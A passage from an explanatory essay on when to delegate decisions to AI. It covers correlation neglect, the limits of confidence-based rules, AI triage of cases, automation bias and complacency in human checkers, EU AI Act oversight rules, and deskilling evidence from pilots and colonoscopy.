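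- person alone: 1 / (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>)
- person with AI, neglecting the overlap: 1/T + 2λτ<sub>A</sub>/T<sup>2</sup>, where T = τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>

The 1/T in the last formula is the error they would have if the two sources were independent, and the rest is the error added by their overlap. The table gives the results for τ<sub>0</sub> = τ<sub>H</sub> = 1 and an overlap of 0.7, along with those for an ideal reasoner who knows how much of the AI's information is new and adjusts for it.

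| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, neglecting overlap | Ideal reasoner with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.514 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.416 |

A weak AI makes the ordinary person's decisions slightly worse, because it adds little new information and the person double-counts what they already knew. With a moderately good AI, the two together decide better than either one alone. With the best AI in the table, the person's mistakes in combining the information outweigh the benefit of their extra knowledge, so the AI should decide alone.

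This pattern holds for intermediate overlap, which in this example means between 0.5 and 0.75. Below 0.5, even a weak AI helps, and the pair does best until the AI becomes good enough to work alone. Above 0.75, the pair is never the best choice, so the person should decide alone until the AI overtakes them, and the AI should take over after that.

Amin and colleagues would never replace an ideal reasoner, because extra information cannot hurt someone who uses it correctly. At worst, they could ignore their own view and follow the AI. Delegation in the model therefore corrects for people's mistakes in using advice, not for limits on how much information they can take in. But the model leaves out the cost of the person's time. In the last row of the table, the ideal reasoner's advantage over the AI is about 0.0002, which would rarely justify paying anyone. When an AI has nearly all of a person's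 information, even perfect judgment might not be worth paying for.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), including some of the same researchers, later applied a version of this model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They used data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they gave its information only about a quarter of the ideal weight. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would have done better alone than with a person, while for Llama the two options were nearly equal. Giving the AI the right weight would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

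The overlap in these data was too small to show whether people were double-counting, so the study supports the model's explanation of underused advice more than its explanation of correlation neglect. In the model, giving the AI too little weight can partly offset counting its evidence twice, so where overlap is high, teaching people to trust the AI more could make them less accurate.

A developer could instead reduce the overlap by training the AI to supply what people tend to miss. This may mean choosing an AI that is less accurate by itself. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that books flights. If people always book business trips themselves because the program doesn't know their employers' rules, its developer should train it for personal trips, even if it gets worse at business ones. The paper proves that finding the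 best design is computationally hard in general, but it gives efficient methods for several broad types of problem.

### Why confidence is not enough

A hospital cannot safely skip this analysis by following whichever of the doctor and the program is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for turning the two stated probabilities into a yes or a no does worse in some situations than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same party. This holds even when both are perfectly calibrated.

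Following the more confident party can fail. In a hypothetical case, a doctor and a program each state the probability that a patient needs a drug.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | Program's estimate | Number who need the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 90 | 40% | 40% | 40 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |

Both are calibrated. Each gives 100 patients a 90% chance of needing the drug, and 90 of them need it. Each gives the other 100 a 40% chance, and 40 of them need it. Either one alone would make the right choice for 150 of the 200 patients. They disagree about 20 patients. In each of these cases, the one giving 90% is more confident, since a 40% chance of needing the drug means only 60% confidence in "no". But the rule of following the more confident one is wrong about all 20 and gets only 140 patients right.

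Calibration describes how often someone is right overall, which can differ from how often they are right when somebody else disagrees. A hospital that had compared both sets of estimates with what happened to past patients would see that nobody in the last two rows needs the drug, and could then make the right choice for 160 patients, more than either party alone. Peng and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants a guarantee needs this kind of joint record, unless the parties' errors are independent. The researchers in the fact-checking experiment had such a record because they measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's confidence.

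The theorem has one exception. If a calibrated party is completely certain, following them is always safe, because nothing anyone else knows could change the answer. So one party could make all the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious errors, such as a prediction that a man who has just broken his leg will go to the cinema. Being 95% sure is not enough. The bail judges described earlier show how readily people overrule a machine when they shouldn't.

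The theorem shows that every such rule fails somewhere, but not that it fails often. Still, it gives a hospital a practical reason to keep collecting data after introducing selective automation. Once the program decides all the routine cases, the hospital stops learning how doctors would have handled them, and its estimates of who does better gradually go out of date. The hospital could avoid this by sending doctors a random sample of routine cases.

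### Who should do the sorting?

A person could look at each case first and pass the difficult ones to the AI, or the AI could go first and pass its difficult ones to the person. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared the two arrangements on 100 photographs, each with ten possible labels. People alone labelled 71.7% correctly, and the AI alone, an image-recognition program from the mid-2010s, labelled 77.0%. When people could pass photographs to the AI, accuracy was 74.0%, which was not significantly better than people alone and was worse than the AI alone. When the AI passed photographs to people, accuracy was 87.0%.

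The AI handed a photograph to a person whenever its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, people's average accuracy. The researchers built these pairs after the experiment by combining the AI's answers with those of people who had labelled every photograph, so nobody worked through a session made up only of the AI's difficult cases. Even so, the gain is large, and 143 of the 146 pairs did at least as well as the AI alone.

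Fügener and colleagues investigated why people sorted cases badly. Their participants did not seem reluctant to use the AI. When advised to delegate every photograph they were uncertain about, they delegated 34% of photographs instead of 13%. Yet their accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, about the same as the AI's. They lacked *metaknowledge*, which means knowing how likely one's own answer is to be right. For photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label correctly, participants' confidence was almost unrelated to a photograph's difficulty. In a later experiment, showing people the right answer after every photograph did not improve how they delegated.

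The trivia players in the previous section seemed to have much better metaknowledge, so this skill may depend a lot on the task and on practice. An organisation should test its staff for it before relying on them to sort cases.

Explanations of how an AI works can help people choose which cases to delegate to it. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn and colleagues (2025) asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of four flats. For each flat, the agents could predict the price themselves or leave the prediction to an AI, without seeing the AI's answer. Some first saw charts of how features such as floor area affected the AI's predictions.

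Agents who had not seen the charts expected to get 54% of the prices right to within 10%, but managed only 11%. Those who had seen them expected 44%, and left 54% of the flats to the AI instead of 41%. They did not become measurably better at predicting prices, but they chose better which flats to keep. The average error, counting both the agents' and the AI's predictions, fell from about €335,000 to €184,000, though the AI alone would have averaged about €114,000. In a second experiment, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Overconfidence again fell, delegation improved, and accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

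More information does not always help people delegate. Spitzer and Holstein (2026) gave some of the 240 participants in *Believing vs. Achieving* details about the data or about where the AI performed well. The information changed how people's beliefs about their own and the AI's abilities affected what they delegated, but it did not make the decisions more accurate. The charts may have helped the estate agents mainly because the AI's reasoning differed from their own, which gave them a reason to doubt themselves.

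These results favour letting the AI sort the cases, provided that its confidence is informative. Fügener and colleagues tested this by blurring the photographs, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. When the AI passed the photographs it was least confident about to people, joint accuracy was still up to nine percentage points higher than the AI's alone. Other AIs may give less useful confidence estimates, as those in the trivia tournament did.

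Letting the AI sort the cases also hides the mistakes it makes confidently. In the hospital example, the first version of the program gets 21 routine cases wrong, and none of them reaches a doctor. The hospital could estimate the number of such mistakes from the random sample it uses to keep its records up to date, but the sample would catch only a few in time to help the patient.

People may mind this arrangement less than one might expect. In an experiment by Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration*, people who received cases from an AI felt more capable. According to Spitzer and Holstein, they also performed better and were more satisfied. Fügener and colleagues suggest that difficult photographs may be more interesting than easy ones, but warn that people lose some control when a machine decides which cases they get.

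### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women tested a cautious version of this arrangement. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a program first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Two radiologists then read each of the highest-scoring mammograms, and only one read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score and marks on suspicious areas.

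*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group with two radiologists and no AI, without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this could be due to chance. Earlier results showed that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer (2026). That is about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200.

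This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment, because the cases were real and the researchers followed the women afterwards. But in the AI group, the program both allocated the readings and advised the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

A person also still decided every case, and the program determined only whether a second radiologist would read the mammogram. A hospital could let the program clear the lowest-risk women by itself, which would save many more readings. To know whether that was safe, the hospital would need to compare the cancers a single radiologist finds in that group with the ones the program would miss alone. It would also need to weigh the value of finding those cancers against the cost of the readings.

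## Can people supervise a machine that is usually right?

Many organisations avoid choosing between a person and a machine by letting the machine decide and having a person check. A hospital might let its program decide every blood-thinner case while a doctor reviews each decision and overrules any that seem wrong. The doctor then has to find a few mistakes among hundreds of decisions, whereas under selective automation she would decide the difficult cases herself.

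If she could do that, the hospital would get the program's accuracy without most of its errors. But people are bad at this kind of work, and it gets harder as the program improves.

### Ten errors in a thousand

Suppose the program makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. The doctor catches three of the errors, but she also overturns 20 decisions that were right. Seven of the original errors remain and she has added 20, so the hospital ends up with 27 wrong decisions instead of 10.

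Twenty mistakes may sound careless, but she made them while reviewing 990 correct decisions, a rate of about 2%. Let e be the share of the program's decisions that are wrong, h the share of those errors she catches, and f the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns. Her checking reduces the number of errors only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f

If the machine gets 1% of 1,000 decisions wrong and the reviewer catches 30% of those errors, she corrects three. Her review reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly overturns fewer than three of the 990 correct decisions, or about 0.3%. Even if she caught all ten errors, overturning 20 correct decisions would leave the hospital worse off.

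The same doctor would be useful with a worse program. If the program made 100 errors, and she caught 30 of them but overturned 2% of the 900 correct decisions, the number of errors would fall to 88. So a hospital that found her checks worthwhile with an early version of the program can't assume they will stay worthwhile after an upgrade.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If the three she caught would have killed patients and the 20 she introduced each meant an extra appointment, she did far more good than harm. With these numbers, her work helps overall only if the errors she catches are, on average, at least about seven times as harmful as the ones she introduces. A check that can only delay something irreversible, such as an operation, is therefore easier to justify, because a mistaken objection does little harm.

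### Watching for rare events

The doctor's 30% catch rate is invented, but people do often miss rare events. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators failed to notice signals late in their shifts. His observers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step per second. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the observers had to press a key when they saw it. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that they missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*.

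Rarity makes people more likely to miss a target, even when they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Unlike Mackworth's observers, the 40 people in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had a machine to rely on. In four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator, they kept the aircraft on target by hand, managed its fuel, and supervised an automatic system meant to detect malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some of them, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

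After about 20 minutes, people who supervised an automated system as one of three tasks were much worse at noticing its failures if its reliability was constant. They caught about a third of the failures, compared with about four-fifths for people whose system's reliability kept changing. This was the first experimental evidence that performance suffers from *automation complacency*, which means checking a machine too little because it is usually right. When supervising the system was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whatever its reliability. A doctor who reviews decisions between appointments is more like the people with three tasks. A full-time checker might do better, but the sessions lasted only half an hour, so they don't show whether anyone can stay alert all day.

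Saying that someone checks "too little" assumes there is a right amount of checking. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure does not prove someone was complacent, because a person who divided their attention sensibly would still miss some. If the doctor spends five minutes on each of the 1,000 decisions, she works for 83 hours and catches three errors, or one every 28 hours. She might reasonably think her other patients need the time more. Telling her to be more careful will not help much if her workload stays the same.

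### Accepting the machine's answer

*Automation bias* means using a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. It overlaps with complacency, but the two can occur separately. A complacent doctor does not open the patient's record, while a doctor with automation bias may have the record open but rely on the program's recommendation instead of reading it.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Suppose the program warns doctors about patients who have had a bleed in the brain. If it doesn't warn a doctor about a bleed and she misses it as a result, she makes an *error of omission*. The program might also give a false warning, perhaps because someone filed another patient's scan in the record. If she then withholds the drug without checking, she makes an *error of commission*.

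*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer aid in a simulated flight task. Its abstract reports that people without an aid outperformed people with a very reliable but imperfect one. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives fuller results for what appears to be the same experiment, and these are more favorable to the aid.

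Eighty students each faced 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, while steering with a joystick. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It was right about 88 events, missed six, and gave a wrong instruction for six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate.

| Events | Correct without aid | Correct with aid |
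|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid silent (6) | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid gives a false instruction (6) | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All (100) | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce and followed an average of 3.9 of its six false instructions. Students without it made almost no errors on those 12 events. But the aid helped so much with the other 88 events that the students who had it still did better overall, by five events.

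The students were much less useful as a check on the aid. Someone who always obeyed it would have got 88 events right, and the students averaged 88.7. They avoided between five and six of its 12 errors but got five events wrong where the aid was right, which cancelled nearly all the benefit. Some of those five may have been slow or clumsy responses, not decisions to overrule the aid.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

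In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and training people that they must verify made no difference to either kind of error. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them followed 2.6 of the six false instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But this teaching did not reduce errors of omission, perhaps because nothing prompts people to check when the machine fails silently, as a false instruction does.

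### Why experts do it too

Professional pilots make the same errors. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false engine-fire message that the other instruments did not support. Every pilot who got the message shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that they would not do so because of a message alone. More experienced pilots were also more likely to miss events that the automation did not report.

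*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and found both in novices and experts. It concluded that practice does not remove complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Skitka's results suggest that the conclusion about automation bias is a little too strong, since one kind of training cut errors of commission by about a third.

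They attribute both problems to attention. People have limited attention and shift it away from whatever seems to be going well. Each time the machine is right, checking it seems less worthwhile. When people don't check and the machine is wrong, they often miss the error, so they learn nothing from it and check even less. Expertise does not break this cycle. A cardiologist can recognize a bad prescription only if she looks at it, and years with a reliable program give her more reason not to. Attention can also lapse while someone is looking at the right gauge. In some experiments, people who made errors of commission had looked at the contradictory reading but apparently had not taken it in.

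A checker who rarely makes the decisions herself may gradually lose the skill she needs to judge them. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

### How much should the machine do?

Automation can take over part or all of a decision. In 2000, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A program for prescribing blood thinners might find the relevant pages of the patient's record, calculate the risk of a stroke, recommend the drug, or send the prescription to the pharmacy unless the doctor cancels it. The program's *degree of automation* is higher when it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

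*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (2014), by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the machine functioned. When it failed, they performed worse, and they understood less of what was going on. The harm was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action.

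A hospital that wants its doctor to catch errors should therefore consider showing her the estimated risks of a stroke and a bleed without a recommendation. She would then have to work out the decision herself and might notice an odd estimate, but she would do somewhat worse on routine cases. If the program fails once in 1,000 cases, the routine gains from a recommendation could easily outweigh the benefit of the extra failures she would catch without one. The exact point at which the harm begins is uncertain because there are only 18 experiments, most of them in simulators.

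### Checking advice from AI

The same pattern appears with AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms alongside suggestions presented as an AI's. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 45%. Because the researchers chose the errors, a real program's errors might be easier or harder to spot.

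Training people to use AI does not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had taken a course in using AI. All of them could consult AI advice on six cases, but for half the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. That half scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those whose advice was always correct. Nobody worked without advice, so the trial can't show whether faulty advice was worse than none.

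Outside the laboratory, nobody plants the errors, and the checker may know less than the AI does. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this situation in *Confirmation bias* (2025). In their first experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions outside their expertise with help from GPT-4, which got 75% of them right. They knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall.

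In the second experiment, people searched online to verify GPT-4's longer answers. Searching made them more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who expects an answer to be right can easily find pages that seem to support it. So requiring reviewers to do research may only make them more confident in the machine's mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten the model alone. They found that the people probably helped partly because they knew things the model did not. GPT-4 is far behind today's models, and people's advantage in knowledge shrinks as models improve.

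People do catch some errors. The physicians in the dermatology trial described earlier avoided about a third of the AI's mistakes. But that AI was wrong on one question in eight, so its mistakes were much more common than in the hospital example, where the rate was ten in 1,000.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet, and killed three crew members. The Patriot system tracks and classifies flying objects, and it can fire by itself or wait for an operator's approval. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar and so would have been heading for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Ten days later, another battery mistook the Hornet for a ballistic missile.

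A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. The task force also noted that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. It would have been right about aircraft 99.99% of the time, yet nearly a third of its missile alarms would have been false.

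The crews' trust in the software was only one cause. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado also blamed the way the Patriot classified targets, the battery's poor communications with other units, and the probable failure of the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. A more suspicious crew would have had about a minute to look for other evidence, and little was available. Supervising a machine takes time and an independent source of information as well as attention. The crew also had good reason not to wait, because a real missile would have killed them.

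### Laws that require a human check

Many governments nevertheless rely on human oversight to make algorithms safe. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them. He also concluded that the policies do harm, because they let agencies adopt faulty algorithms on the promise that someone will catch the errors. When an error gets through, the agency can blame the employee who approved it. The economist Johannes Walter similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

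Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that any human check it proposes works. The public could then review the plan before anyone approved it. Putting the burden of proof on the agency is sensible, but it can also protect a worse status quo. If doctors alone make 60 errors in 1,000 decisions and the program makes 10, patients suffer while the hospital gathers its evidence. A fair rule would also make the hospital show how well its current process works.

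The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law of this kind. The text of the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
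- "remain aware" of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer has to catch. Its awareness requirement resembles the only remedy that worked in Skitka's second experiment, and that remedy reduced errors of commission but not of omission. She also found that adding a second person did not help, which gives reason to doubt the two-person rule. But she did not test that rule directly, because her pairs watched the same screen together and the Act requires separate checks.

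In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the organisation that uses the system controls many of the causes, such as the overseer's workload and motivation. Article 26 requires that organisation to appoint competent overseers but does not specifically address automation bias. The provider's duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer was biased would often require knowing what an unbiased one would have decided, which is impossible for many decisions.

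Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as education, asylum and criminal justice. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which would probably include the blood-thinner program as a medical device. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

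The European Union attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias, and the delay leaves time to include it. A standard could, for example, require providers to measure how many errors typical overseers catch.

### How to make a check work

Defenders of oversight can reply that these experiments tested badly designed checks. An organisation could check fewer decisions more thoroughly. Suppose two doctors audit a random 200 of the 1,000 decisions, taking as long as they need and forming their own view before they see the program's. They would expect to find two of the ten errors and leave the other eight in place. The sample also has about an 11% chance of containing none of the errors, since each has an 80% chance of falling outside it (0.8<sup>10</sup>). An audit like this can't protect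 most of the individual patients, but it can reveal a rising error rate or errors involving the same drug, so that the hospital can fix the program.

Planted errors can show whether a checker is paying attention. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags for this purpose. If the hospital planted 40 false decisions among the 1,000 and the doctor caught 12, it would know her catch rate was probably between 18% and 45%. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may make her better at finding them, as Wolfe's results suggest. But the planted errors have to resemble the program's real ones, which the hospital may not know, and someone has to make sure none of the planted errors reaches a patient.

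A related remedy is to return control to the operator from time to time, which *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes as a well-understood way to prevent complacency. The doctor could decide every twentieth case without seeing the program's answer. The hospital would lose some accuracy on those cases if she is less accurate than the program, but it would also learn how the two compare.

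The doctor could use the program's confidence to decide which cases to review. Suppose it flags its 50 least certain decisions, which include six of the ten errors. If she reviews only those and still catches 30% of errors and wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions, she catches about two errors and introduces one. The total falls from ten to about nine, instead of rising to 27. If the time she saves lets her catch four of the six, it falls to about seven. Either way, she misses the four errors that weren't flagged.

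Finally, a checker needs enough time and the authority to overrule the machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they expected to have to justify their accuracy or their overall performance. Many workplaces instead ask employees to explain themselves only when they depart from the machine's answer, which rewards agreement. But authority to overrule the machine can make decisions worse, as it did for most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm. The hospital would have to count both the machine errors the doctor corrects and the correct answers she overrules before deciding how much authority to give her. Better interfaces may also help people notice when a machine is wrong.

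### Delegate more, or not at all?

Suppose the hospital tries these remedies and the doctor still catches only three of the program's ten errors and overturns 20 good decisions. The hospital then has a good reason to stop her reviews, but it still has to choose whether the program should decide alone. If doctors working alone make 60 errors in 1,000 decisions, and the program's ten errors are no worse in kind, the hospital should probably let the program decide. But if one of the ten is likely to be a fatal dose that no doctor would prescribe, the hospital might keep the decisions with doctors until someone fixes the program.

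The research therefore supports premise 4, that a person with the machine's help does worse than the machine alone, mainly when the person reviews finished decisions that are nearly all correct. It has less bearing on arrangements where the person adds information before the machine decides, or decides a selected group of cases. It does not support premise 3, because a machine can be hard to supervise and still decide badly. For example, the difficulty of checking 10,000 predictions of reoffending is no evidence that the predictions are good.

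A hospital could first evaluate the program as if nobody were going to check its decisions. If the program is good enough on that assumption, the doctor's time is probably better spent on audits or difficult cases. If it is not, the hospital should use it only after showing, for example by planting errors, that the doctor's check removes enough of the harm. Without such a test, managers who expect a doctor to catch errors may approve a program they would otherwise have rejected, and the doctor may approve its decisions because she assumes the managers would not have bought an unsafe program.

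## What does delegation do to human skill?

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what happens when engineers automate the routine running of an industrial plant and keep a person for emergencies. The operator normally only watches, so their skills fade from lack of use. A once experienced operator may then handle the plant like a beginner, overcorrecting so that it swings above and below its target. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

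She also saw a problem that would take longer to appear. The operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, but later operators would not have that experience. She doubted that classroom teaching could replace it, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results.

The same thing can happen to decisions. In the earlier blood-thinner example, the program makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and doctors make 60, so in each case the hospital does better by letting the program decide. But the doctors may make only 60 errors because they decide such cases every week, and after five years without practice they might make 120. No single delegated case measurably reduces their skill, so a hospital that compares the program with its doctors one case at a time will miss the decline.

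*Deskilling* is losing an ability, or failing to gain it, because a machine does the work. A cardiologist may lose a skill she once had, a junior doctor may never acquire it, and either may become unable to tell whether the program is right. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, considers the cardiologist's problem the most visible and the simplest to treat. Her test scores fall, and practicing again should restore the skill. The junior doctor's problem is harder to see because there is no earlier score to compare with.

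### Pilots who let the computer navigate

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that tells the pilot which control movements to make. They could still control the aircraft, and strayed from their assigned course once in 48 opportunities while arriving at the airport without either aid.

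The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were. All 16 had once learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it, because a flight computer now does the work. When they had to navigate by beacon, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no navigation errors.

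The researchers also disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments. When their altimeters began to lag, all the pilots remarked that something was wrong. But five did not check the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude.

The study had no measurements of these pilots' skills from before their years with automation, and no comparison group that had kept practising. It therefore shows that their navigation was weak, but not how much automation had weakened it. Better evidence on the cause comes from an experiment published in 1971, which Casner and colleagues set out to follow up. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Hand-eye skills held up well, but the ability to remember procedures and visualise the aircraft's position deteriorated significantly. Flying rules reflect this difference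 by allowing a pilot to go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but only six months before losing the right to fly by instruments.

Deciding whether to prescribe a drug seems closer to navigating than to steering, so the doctors' skill may be the kind that fades quickly.

### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4%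 of 648 patients after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or work without it, so something else may have caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but also report that the centres' workload nearly doubled. Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest drops, as one would expect if those initial rates were high by chance.

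Margondai and colleagues add that the number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But both that number (from 0.54 to 0.43) and the share of patients with an adenoma fell by about a fifth. The number of adenomas varies more from patient to patient, so the same fall is harder to distinguish from chance. It is more reassuring that doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

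When using the AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was no better than before they had it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become worse at finding them, with the AI making up only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation, and suggest that some trials have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened.

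Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have become less attentive, as Budzyń and colleagues propose. Patients would be harmed either way, but extra practice would help less with inattention than with lost skill.

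A longer study in Japan found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve in examinations without AI, and the others stayed about the same. This study was observational too, and it excluded examinations by novices, so neither study covers people who learn the job with AI.

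*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a design that could settle the question. An organisation would give a tool to its teams in a random order and regularly test everyone on the same cases without it. Teams still waiting for the tool would show how skills would have changed anyway.

### Learning with the answer one click away

Randomised experiments have given clearer results for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. The trial covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a tutoring version designed to give hints instead of answers,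 and some without AI.

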